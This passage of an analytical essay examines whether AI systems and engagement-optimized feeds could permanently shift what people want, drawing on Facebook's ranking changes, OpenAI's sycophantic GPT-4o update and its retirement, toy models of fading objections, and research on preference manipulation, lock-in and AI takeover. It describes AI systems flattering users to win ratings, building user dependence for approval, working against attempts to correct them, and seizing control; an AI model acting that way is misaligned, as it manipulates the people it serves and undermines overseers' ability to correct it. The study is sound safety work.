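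If the account is right, the parties were in much the same position as the students. A party that stayed polite while its rivals attacked would lose its audience to them, so each could dislike the new style of politics and still adopt it. The drift could continue even while politicians and Facebook's researchers still objected to it.

Facebook later undid part of the change. In 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how much it predicted people would reshare them. According to an internal note, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this to other subjects if it would substantially reduce the interactions that the new measure counted. Facebook also cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages, reaching zero by September 2020. Company researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content without becoming less active, the Washington Post reported in 2021.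 That year Facebook also began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. All of these revisions adjusted the proxy without replacing it, and the last came more than three and a half years after the original change.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT have objected both to a sycophantic model and to losing it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of absurd flattery, including praise for bad ideas, and in response the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests with samples of users had looked good, and OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers felt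 that the model's manner was slightly off.

OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its earlier version, which many users found warm and encouraging. On 7 August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time on a test designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. People attached to GPT-4o protested at once, and some said it was like losing a friend. OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back within days, and a week after the launch it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

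Several families sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. In January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably several hundred thousand people. Some of them campaigned and petitioned to keep it, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

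The six-month delay is the clearest real example so far of people's attachment to an AI system hindering its correction. Users pushed for the return of a model that its maker considered more sycophantic than its successor, and they temporarily succeeded.

But the case only loosely fits the argument about changing preferences. OpenAI removed GPT-4o partly to simplify a confusing list of models, and some users missed it for practical reasons, such as how it handled their creative writing. Nobody measured what these users wanted before they used GPT-4o, so their attachment may reflect a liking for warmth they already had. The trial by Kirk and colleagues makes it plausible that the model strengthened that liking, since over four weeks, people randomly assigned to a warmer chatbot became sadder about leaving it.

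OpenAI was also in a good position to overrule these users. By February almost everyone else was using its newer models, and lawsuits gave it a reason to drop the old one. A company that earned most of its income from its most attached users would find the same decision much harder.

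## What would make the loss of objections permanent

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because few people still wanted to keep it. Conversely, proxy drift would become permanent if the people who want a system changed became too few to change it and stayed too few. Whether that happens depends on how quickly people stop objecting, how quickly others start, and whether anything interrupts their exposure to the system.

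### A small model with invented numbers

Suppose 60% of a country's adults object to how its most popular apps work, and forcing a correction takes 40%. Each year, using the apps leads 10% of the objectors to stop objecting. Over the same year, a share $r$ of everyone else starts to object, perhaps because they got bored, read an exposé or watched a nephew fail his exams. If $O_t$ is the share who object in year $t$, then

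$$O_{t+1} = 0.9\,O_t + r\,(1 - O_t)$$

All of these numbers are invented, and the model illustrates only how they combine.

With $r$ at 5%, the share of objectors falls from 60% to 56% in the first year, drops below 40% in year nine and settles near a third. With $r$ at 15%, six in every hundred adults stop objecting each year and six others start, so the share stays at 60%.

If a court order takes the apps away in year nine, people stop losing their objections, while those who had lost theirs keep regaining them at the same rate as before. With $r$ at 5%, the share is back above 40% a year later.

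| Share of non-objectors who start objecting each year | Objectors after nine years | Objectors in the long run | Time to get back to 40% if exposure stops in year nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 60% | Never fell below it |
| 5% | 39.5% | 33% | 1 year |
| 1% | 27% | 9% | 20 years |
| 0% | 23% | 0% | Never |

Only the bottom row shows a loss of objections that would be permanent whatever happened to the apps. In the two rows above it, the share of objectors stays low only while people keep using the apps. The loss is therefore permanent only if people almost never revert or if nobody can interrupt their exposure. Even uninterrupted exposure may not be enough when $r$ is 5%, because a scandal that turned a tenth of the contented majority into objectors would immediately raise the share from 33% to 40%.

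The long-run share is $r/(r+0.1)$, so it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If 1% of objectors gave up each year and 0.5% of the others took their place, the share would still settle at a third, but it would take 92 years to fall below 40%. Slow influence therefore leaves a lot of time for correction. Even in the faster version, there are enough objectors for the first eight years, so the drift becomes permanent only if correction takes longer than that.

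Nobody has measured either rate for objections. The nearest evidence is about other attitudes and habits, and it varies widely. Smartphone habits faded within months, but East Germans' wish for a larger state outlasted reunification by decades. Seven weeks without X's algorithm hardly changed the views of its long-term users. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models shifts people's value priorities toward personal concerns, but only temporarily.

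### When people's own opinions come back to them as evidence

Some published models supply mechanisms that would keep $r$ low. One of them is the model by Qiu and colleagues in which a group settles on a false belief once $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ exceeds 1. Its equations show why the threshold falls there. Each person has some confidence $p$ from their own observations, which grows by the same amount at every step. They also have a total confidence $q$, which adds whatever they take from the AI. The AI does the same with what it learns from people:

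$$q^{\text{person}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_1 \sum_{\text{people}} q^{\text{person}}_t$$

One unit of confidence that starts with one person adds $\lambda_1$ to the AI's confidence. The AI's next answer then adds $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ to the confidence of each of the $N-1$ other people, or $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ in total. If this product is below 1, the added confidence shrinks with each round trip. In the earlier example of a release to 150 people, it is 1.5, so the original unit grows to about 58 units after ten round trips. People's own observations add only a constant amount at each step, so they can't keep up, and the group's early beliefs outweigh everything it learns later. In numerical tests, every run with the product at 1.1 settled on a false value, while runs at 0.9 approached the truth.

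Suppose people judge how well an AI assistant serves them partly by asking the assistant, which has learned from their ratings. They could all become certain that it serves them well and stop objecting, even though what they want hasn't changed.

However, the theorem does not distinguish people from machines. It also implies that twelve villagers who never consult an AI, but give each other's opinions a weight of 0.1, will become certain of something false, because $11 \times 0.1$ is more than 1. Villages do sometimes hold false beliefs for generations, but they also drop many. Presumably people often notice when three neighbours are repeating the same rumour, which nobody in the model can do.

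AI systems may be able to learn the same skill. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to use records of where each report came from, so that they would not count a repeated report as new evidence. After reports passed through eight relays, the models' confidence had drifted about 90% less than that of models with ordinary training. The test supplied these records, but a chatbot talking to millions of people would rarely have them.

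Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using a language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary, after which each simulated person reconsidered. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the scale. In one case, a population that started out split between the two ends was almost unanimous after 200 rounds. The simulated people received no new evidence from outside, and Qiu and colleagues want to test what happens when they do.

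Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real use is mixed. They analyzed about 838,000 conversations, from 167,000 users, in WildChat, a one-year collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through another website. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop narrows people's thinking, variety should fall over time, and should start falling faster when users get a new version of the model that has learned from more recent users.

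Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward after all three model updates with usable data, although one alternative measure showed the opposite for one update. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the results early evidence and can't explain the drops. A narrower range of topics in messages to a chatbot is also very different from a belief that no evidence can shift. The researchers add that some forces work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and the abilities that AI systems gain from sources other than people.

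### Assistants that hold people to their past values

Tomašev and colleagues model values directly. A person's values are a list of numbers, $V$. The person's AI assistant keeps its own estimate of them, $M$, and $E$ stands for the values that would suit current conditions. Without the terms for friends' influence and random exploration, the update rule is

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,M_t + \lambda V_t$$

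The assistant pulls the person toward its estimate with strength $\alpha$, experience pulls them toward $E$ with strength $w$, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$. Because the estimate is an average of what the person used to value, the assistant slows changes in their values.

The paper's standard settings are 0.1 for $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ and 0.05 for $w$. If conditions move steadily by 0.002 a step, the paper's standard speed, someone without an assistant ends up 0.04 behind them, and someone with an assistant ends up 0.08 behind. But the assistant's estimate is only 0.02 behind the person. The probability that the person uses the assistant is $e^{-5d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between $V$ and $M$, so at $d = 0.02$ it is 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The assistant seems to understand its user well, so the user keeps relying on it while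 both fall behind changing conditions. In an extension of the model, flattery makes the assistant seem even closer to the user than it is, which makes the trap harder to escape.

They also simulated a sudden large change in conditions. When assistants had a strong influence ($\alpha = 0.5$), people were still far from the new conditions at the end of the run, and were still using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a state may persist. In the two equations above, however, it is not lock-in, because it eventually ends if conditions stop changing. The pull of experience never goes away, and the assistant's estimate follows the person. With the standard values for the other settings, the gap between people and the new conditions eventually halves about every 90 steps, compared with every 14 steps without an assistant.

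The delay can also spread to institutions. In another version of the model, conditions depend partly on what people already value, as laws and customs do. If society's norms respond to public opinion as quickly as individuals respond to norms, society without assistants changes at half the speed at which outside events would push it. With assistants at the standard settings, that fraction falls to a third.

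This brake differs from proxy drift because the assistant draws people back to what they used to value, whereas an engagement-driven feed draws them toward whatever scores well. Such an assistant might even protect someone from the feed, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding on to past values could protect people against harmful change. But if the feed had already changed someone before the assistant learned their tastes, the assistant would slow their return to their earlier values after they quit the feed, which means a lower $r$ in the small model.

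Both published models describe assistants that learn from their users, so we can learn little about recommender systems from them. Tomašev and colleagues also model a fixed population, with no births or deaths, and say their results apply only within a generation.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

None of these models includes an AI that seeks power. Christiano's slow catastrophe doesn't at first either, which led other researchers to ask why people wouldn't eventually correct it. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes five mechanisms that could prevent that correction, with historical examples of each.

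| Mechanism | How it hinders correction | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up the system alone falls behind rivals | Power companies kept burning fossil fuels |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the system lobby against limits | Oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measured results look good, and the harm is hard to measure | The Māori at first gained from trade with the British |
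| Dependency and lost skills | Society can no longer manage without the system | Farming communities grew too large to go back to hunting and gathering |
| Opposition | The system works against attempts to change it | The British in New Zealand turned to confiscation and war |

Clarke thinks the first three delay a correction, and that only dependency or opposition would make the situation permanent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that those two were also his main reasons for expecting lock-in.

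Preference change partly belongs under opposition, because Clarke expects AI systems eventually to manipulate human values, for instance through highly addictive games or persuasive media. But the argument about fading objections adds to the list, since a feed can change what people want even when nobody is threatening to reform it. By contrast, even Clarke's cautious example of opposition involves a reaction to complaints. An AI police service that must minimize complaints by the end of each day would have no reason to run a long campaign against complaining, but it might better protect people who don't complain.

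Dependency matters in the small model because it could make exposure permanent. Clarke compares AI to electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but they probably wouldn't switch off the power. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, argue that this kind of dependence is already emerging, as people lose skills to AI and become vulnerable to its failures.

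The electricity comparison also suggests a weakness in this part of the argument, since a country can replace coal with solar panels without giving up electric light. A society could likewise correct a proxy by changing what a system optimizes, even while depending on the system completely. X, for example, cut the weight its feed gave to replies without closing the feed. Dependency would make a bad proxy permanent only if it also left people unable or unwilling to change the objective. In a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, Christiano gave two reasons they might be unable to. People may have nothing comparably efficient to hand the work to, and by the time they realize things are going badly, the AI systems may control the means of replacing them.

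Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows how dependence could build up even when an AI can only give advice. Someone who starts using an assistant for driving directions soon stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone, although their goals haven't changed. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, then

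$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades with disuse, and $\eta$ is how strongly the adviser's messages build it up. The equation has the same form as the small model, with reliance in place of objections.

An adviser that earns approval in each round gains by spending some rounds on building reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive but doesn't restore what the person has already lost. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work, so the model covers only the case of a person who still objects but has come to rely on the adviser.

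### Is a half-bad state stable?

Commenting on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that the intermediate scenarios are unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI (AI that tries to do what they want), they would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they have lost the power to undo such things, they would go on to lose nearly all control. On this view, a world of contented people and bad proxies would not last for centuries.

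Christiano didn't answer that comment, but his earlier replies to Shulman are relevant. He thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them to avoid the most blatant failures, such as AI systems killing people, for a long time by the standards of a fast-moving world, and to have AI systems that helped defend them against others. He expected this to break down eventually. He agreed that AI systems would take over soon after things went wrong, perhaps within about a year, and that Part I describes the last period in which people could still have prevented it. A later commenter quoted his more recent statement that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in".

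Christiano and Shulman therefore disagree more about the intermediate steps than about the outcome, and neither expects bad proxies to become permanent mainly because people stop minding them. Anyone who thinks this could happen needs a separate argument.

Shulman's reasoning assumes that people who can undo the manipulation will want to. One possible argument for permanence is that if their preferences changed, they would have the tools and not use them. In the interview, Christiano describes this possibility as a risk separate from misaligned AI. A society that becomes the wrong sort has nobody outside it to point out the mistake, and its members are "sort of by construction now happy" with where they are.

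For this to work, though, the change would have to reach almost everyone. In the small model with $r$ at 5%, a third of adults still object, and they would have the same powerful AI as everyone else. A few hundred of them could use it to audit a feed, design a better one or run a campaign. Companies would have AI too, so it isn't clear who would have the advantage, but the contented majority would at least keep hearing from people who object.

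Timing is another difficulty. In the same interview, Christiano guessed that somewhere between one and five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. If control of the economy changed hands in three years, it would matter little that people's objections faded over a decade. A slow change in preferences is more dangerous if AI progress stalls, or if people keep their authority through the transition and then use it to preserve whatever they have come to like.

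### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another route to permanence that also needs no coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has reasons to educate and listen to them. If its money comes from taxing AI profits instead, those reasons weaken. Voters might then object as much as before but with little effect.

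Culture shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread, much as organisms do. In the past, ideas and customs could spread only through people, so a custom that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. AI systems can write songs, arguments and stories, choose which ones to pass on, and talk to each other. Once a harmful idea can spread without healthy human followers, the harm it does to people no longer limits its spread.

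Speed would be a separate problem even if AI systems tried only to please people. Over recent decades, societies slowly learned to be wary of spam, online radicalization and addictive games. Kulveit and colleagues call this wariness cultural "antibodies" and worry that AI will produce new hazards faster than people can learn to recognize them. In the small model, this would raise the rate at which people stop objecting and lower the rate at which others start. Kulveit and colleagues also note that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, which makes it hard to say when a culture has gone wrong.

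Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence, leaving people with plenty to enjoy but little say over where society goes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences and are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but remain marginal in the countries around them.

Such a loss might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. People often hand over decisions while keeping the ability to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that human influence could shrink, but the claim that nobody could recover it depends on AI systems displacing people in the economy, the state and culture at once, so that people could not use any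 one of these to regain influence in the others.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their story contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People appear in it as onlookers, although rapid technological change has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did so in the 1830s. Screenwriters have gone on strike over AI, and a few campaigners have gone on hunger strike. Psychologists also have evidence of reactance, the urge to resist perceived limits on one's freedom. Jedlička expects these reactions to interact with AI's spread, so the future could branch or reverse instead of moving in one direction.

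This criticism is stronger against the economic part of the argument than against the cultural part. People are unlikely to come to like losing their income, so workers displaced by AI would probably go on objecting whatever they watched. Reactance, however, requires people to feel pushed, and a companion that gradually changes someone's tastes may never produce that feeling. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so their example shows that people object but not that objecting leads to correction. Jedlička adds that attachment to AI could counteract reactance, and that people whose livelihoods depend on AI may organize to defend it.

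### Rival societies, new generations and better advice

A country where nobody objects could still learn from one where people do. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under American, European and Chinese rules, which would leave several societies to compare. Shulman imagined a more extreme and lasting division, in which AI systems had taken over some countries while people still governed others.

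Comparing societies helps only if they stay different. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people who strongly influence one another all drift to the average of their groups' values, even when the groups' circumstances call for different ones. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that if most countries use the same few assistants, their citizens may receive much the same advice. They doubt that behaviour untouched by AI still exists to use as a baseline. Researchers can keep old data, but they can't make the people who produce new data independent again.

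For competition to correct the loss, a rival society must also survive. Christiano expects countries that hold back AI to fall behind, but restraining a feed is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI. A country that stopped its video apps from keeping teenagers up all night might do better in school and at work, and its neighbours might copy it. But competition corrects only the harms that make a society weaker. If people lost interest in friendship or politics while AI systems kept the factories running, rival societies would gain no advantage.

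New generations are a more dependable source of change, as in reunified Germany, because older people inevitably die. To include them in the small model, suppose that 1.5% of adults are replaced each year by young people, 60% of whom object when they come of age. In the slow version, where 1% of objectors stop each year and 0.5% of the others start, the share of objectors now settles at 47% instead of a third, and the drift never gets past the threshold. In the fast version, where 10% stop and 5% start, it settles at only 36%, because the apps change people's views much faster than new adults arrive.

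The outcome then depends on what young people think when they become adults. If only 20% of them object, the share of people objecting in the slow version settles at 27%, lower than it would with no new adults. The idea of shifting baselines implies that they might well start out contented, though American teenagers' growing criticism of social media is some evidence against that.

AI could also help people notice what has happened to them. Shah suggested in reply to Christiano's essay that as AI improves, people will use it to improve their own reasoning, which could solve the slow catastrophe by default. The finding that chatbots can weaken conspiracy beliefs gives this some support. Another commenter argued that a partly aligned AI used to fix alignment may aim at the wrong thing there too, unless people can check its answers. It is harder for people to check an answer about whether their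 own tastes have gone wrong, because they would judge it by those tastes.

People would also have to ask an assistant about their habits, and someone who enjoys every evening on a video app has little reason to do so. An assistant could raise the subject unprompted, but if its maker trains it on users' ratings and users dislike being told, the assistant will soon learn not to.

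## Which preference changes count as harm, and how systems could be restrained

People who no longer mind a feed would not say it had harmed them. Suppose Iris reads novels in the evening and despises the short-video app her friends use. She installs it to watch a clip from her brother. A year later she spends two hours a night on it, loves it, and can't remember why she found novels so absorbing. She would now vote against a proposal to restrict the app, though her earlier self would have complained about the change.

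If people come to care about whatever a proxy rewards, the gap between the proxy and what they want closes, and one could say that proxy drift has ended instead of becoming permanent. Anyone who calls this outcome a harm needs some standard besides what people want after their preferences have changed.

### Whose judgement of Iris counts

The obvious standard for judging the change is what Iris wanted before. She despised the app then, so by that standard the year was a loss. But by the same standard, someone who comes to love the opera they once mocked is also worse off. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021) makes a similar complaint about theories that require people to stick to whichever plan they liked best at the outset. He sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should constrain later decisions so tightly.

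In cases of temptation, though, the earlier judgement seems to deserve priority. Pettigrew describes wanting to spend five minutes on social media, wanting thirty once logged on, and thinking again after logging off that five would have been best. The person rejects the wish for thirty minutes both before and after having it. Many of the smartphone habits described earlier look like this, because they fade and people say they would rather have less of them. But Iris still loves the app, so she has not returned to her earlier judgement.

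Judging by later preferences leads to the opposite conclusion. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges" (ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option), proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given full information and no errors of reasoning. Iris is glad, so the app passes. But so would the government in Pettigrew's example, which uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone who is dead set against adopting a child into adopting one. The new parent comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and is glad of it. The more completely a system changes what people want, the more likely it is to pass this test.

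One repair is to require approval both before and after, which would rule out Iris's conversion and the forced adoption. Pettigrew (2023) rejects this too in *Nudging for changing selves*, with the example of a person who values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120 before adopting a child. Afterwards they value everything less, with parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. They prefer parenthood at both times and would approve of a nudge toward it, yet they would have been better off staying childless and living with a slight regret. An app that made its users value everything less, but still value the app most, would also pass this test.

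Pettigrew proposes weighing all of these judgements together. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a summary of his 2019 book of that name, treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them and should give the others' values some weight. If the present self counts for three-quarters and the future self for a quarter, the unhappy parent's adoption is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying childless, so the nudge is illegitimate.

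Suppose the old Iris values evenings with novels at 12 and evenings with the app at 2, and the new Iris values evenings with the app at 20. If she never installs the app, novels stay at 12. Before installing it, she gives her current values three-quarters of the weight and her later values one-quarter, so the app is worth ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 20 = 6.5 and she should refuse. A year later, the new Iris's values get three-quarters of the weight, so the app is worth 15.5 and she approves. Pettigrew requires approval at both times, so the app fails.

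But if the app could make her value it at 50 instead of 20, its value beforehand would rise to 14, and it would pass. Pettigrew accepts this result for a person who is reluctant to adopt a child but would become devoted to the child. For a company tuning a feed, it creates a bad incentive, because a preference change that counts as harm could pass if the company made the new preference strong enough.

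The weights people give their past and future selves could block this. Pettigrew allows people to give little weight to a future self they don't recognize, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. He also thinks people may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them, as when Iris spent years learning Russian so that she could later read Tolstoy. Most people have never set such weights, however, and for them Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favour it. He concedes that everyone's goals come partly from family, friends and the media, but he worries about a government, or another actor with great power over people's lives, deciding what those goals will be. A company that ranks entertainment for a billion people seems to be such an actor.

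Another option is to ask what people want to want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) defines a meta-preference as a preference about a preference. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. On this view, whether the app harmed Iris depends on facts that her viewing record doesn't contain. It did her a favour if she used to wish that she could relax with something silly, but wronged her if she dreaded becoming a person who can't finish a book.

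Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should warn people before showing them something likely to change their tastes, and ask whether they mind, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This would help most with changes that people regret, and less with permanent drift, because meta-preferences can change too. Pettigrew points out that they often change along with ordinary preferences, as when new parents are glad to have become people who put their children first. Iris is probably now glad that she likes the app. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but admit that a recommender could set out to change them and that nobody knows how hard this would be.

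Nora Ammann judges a preference change by how it came about, which avoids choosing between the two Irises. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, a change is illegitimate if something seriously impedes a person's ability to direct it and correct its course. To judge Iris's case, we would ask, for example, whether she could see what was happening to her evenings and whether autoplay made it hard to stop when she tried. If a sister had openly talked her into trying the app for a month, the same love of it could have been legitimate.

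A workable version needs to be more precise. Ammann counts recommenders' steering of whole populations as illegitimate, but Iris also made hundreds of small free choices to keep watching. Sharma and colleagues had to draw a similar line when they searched real conversations for distorted values. They did not count a change as distortion if the user reflected on the AI's view, thoughtfully took it in, and felt that it represented their own values. The last condition brings back later endorsement as a test, and Iris would meet it.

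Even so, legitimacy of process fits the argument about permanence better than the other standards do. Lock-in is worse than an ordinary change of taste because people lose the means of reconsidering. That is a loss to Iris even if she would choose the app again after reconsidering, and establishing the loss doesn't require showing that novels are better than videos.

### Eight objectives, each with a flaw

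Engineers would have to turn one of these standards into something a system can maximize. Carroll and colleagues, whose model of changing preferences includes the example of Bob and the conspiracy content, compared eight candidate objectives. They also used a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate being a poet.

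| Objective | Whose judgement it uses | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob if there are more than two steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Makes Derek a miserable poet, and can freeze values |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person they would have become without the system | Still makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people change for the better |
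| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with a ban on altering how they change | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still serves clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
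| ParetoUD | Everyone the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without having to define it. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for what the system does in each situation, has this property if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

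Here $EU_\theta$ is the total value that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ expects, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Any version of the person can veto a policy. From the remaining policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another.

In Bob's case, the original Bob vetoes every option except inaction. The AI personal trainer example has the same mathematical structure, so the tired self vetoes the trainer too. Yet many people would welcome the trainer, and tutors and therapists exist to change people. When inaction is the only option left, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

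They also match the objectives to existing practice. Ordinary chatbot training comes closest to final reward, since people compare replies after reading them. A model can win the comparison by flattering those people or hiding information.

These toy examples prove that each objective can fail, but they do not show how often it would. They also assume that the system knows every state a person could reach and how the person would judge things in each, so real systems would have a harder time. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose judgement counts.

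### When guarding against drift freezes values

Optimizing initial reward can be unsafe, even though the system gains nothing by changing tastes that it will never use again. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he likes. From then on, the system counts each piece of conspiracy content as +100. If something later restores the original Bob, who would rate the same content at −100, the system still counts it as +100 and turns him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

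Their other example is a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie. Engineers learn Charlie's preferences at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and then train the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over long conversations. It will encourage the unhealthy thinking even if he would otherwise have begun to question it. Learning his preferences again each year might not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same. The assistants in Tomašev and colleagues' model hold people back less strongly, because they slowly adjust as their users change.

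The same thing could happen to a whole society. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, said that one incentive to fix values too early is to protect them from manipulation, corruption or drift. AI systems might then embody frozen versions of human values that are terrible by the standard of people's true values. Christiano replied that this was a separate problem from getting AI systems to try to do what people want, though solving the second problem might produce AI that helps with the first.

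Dai's warning is a problem for anyone worried about Iris. A government concerned about how feeds were changing its citizens could order every AI system to protect the values people held in 2026. That would stop feeds from changing people's values, but it would also prevent the next moral improvement. Ammann's workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, therefore requires that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

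### Penalizing unnatural shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made the most developed attempt to restrain a recommender in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They want companies to predict, before launching a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences.

Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on a company's records of which items it offered each user and which ones the user chose. The network estimates the user's tastes at each step by finding tastes that would explain the next choice. To test a new recommender, they let it offer items to a user simulated by the network. They then sample the user's choice, treat it as real, estimate the tastes that follow, and repeat. Many runs of this simulation produce a forecast of how the new system would change people's preferences.

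They then need something to compare the forecast with. Ideally, they would use the tastes people would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely. Since no data on such people exist, they use the tastes that users would develop if the recommender picked items at random, and call these changes natural preference shifts. At each step, the recommender earns

$$\hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

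where $\hat r(u)$ measures how well the chosen item suits tastes $u$. The formula scores the same item by the user's current tastes $u_t^{\pi}$, by their original tastes $u_0$, and by the tastes $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ they would have had with random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two count. Suppose a clip suits today's Iris at 3, the old Iris at −2 and the natural Iris at 0, while an interview with a novelist scores 1, 2 and 2. With both weights at 1, the interview wins by 5 to 1, although the clip would win on engagement.

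Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes they could observe directly. They designed these users to choose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them toward those tastes.

| Recommender | Suits current tastes (engagement) | Suits original tastes | Suits natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
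| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by drawing users into one small region of possible tastes. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but the sum in the last row is high partly because the system was trained to maximize it.

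The penalty also reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by nearly 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss. Numbers from a toy world don't transfer to real companies, but the short-video engineers mentioned earlier counted a gain of a small fraction of one per cent as significant. Such a firm seems very unlikely to volunteer for a loss of even a few per cent.

These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized system using only the learned model of users, it did almost as well, with a sum of 15.52. But when they used the learned model to judge systems, it ranked them in the right order but gave the unpenalized long-term system 8.91 instead of 6.33, so an auditor relying on it would have underestimated the harm.

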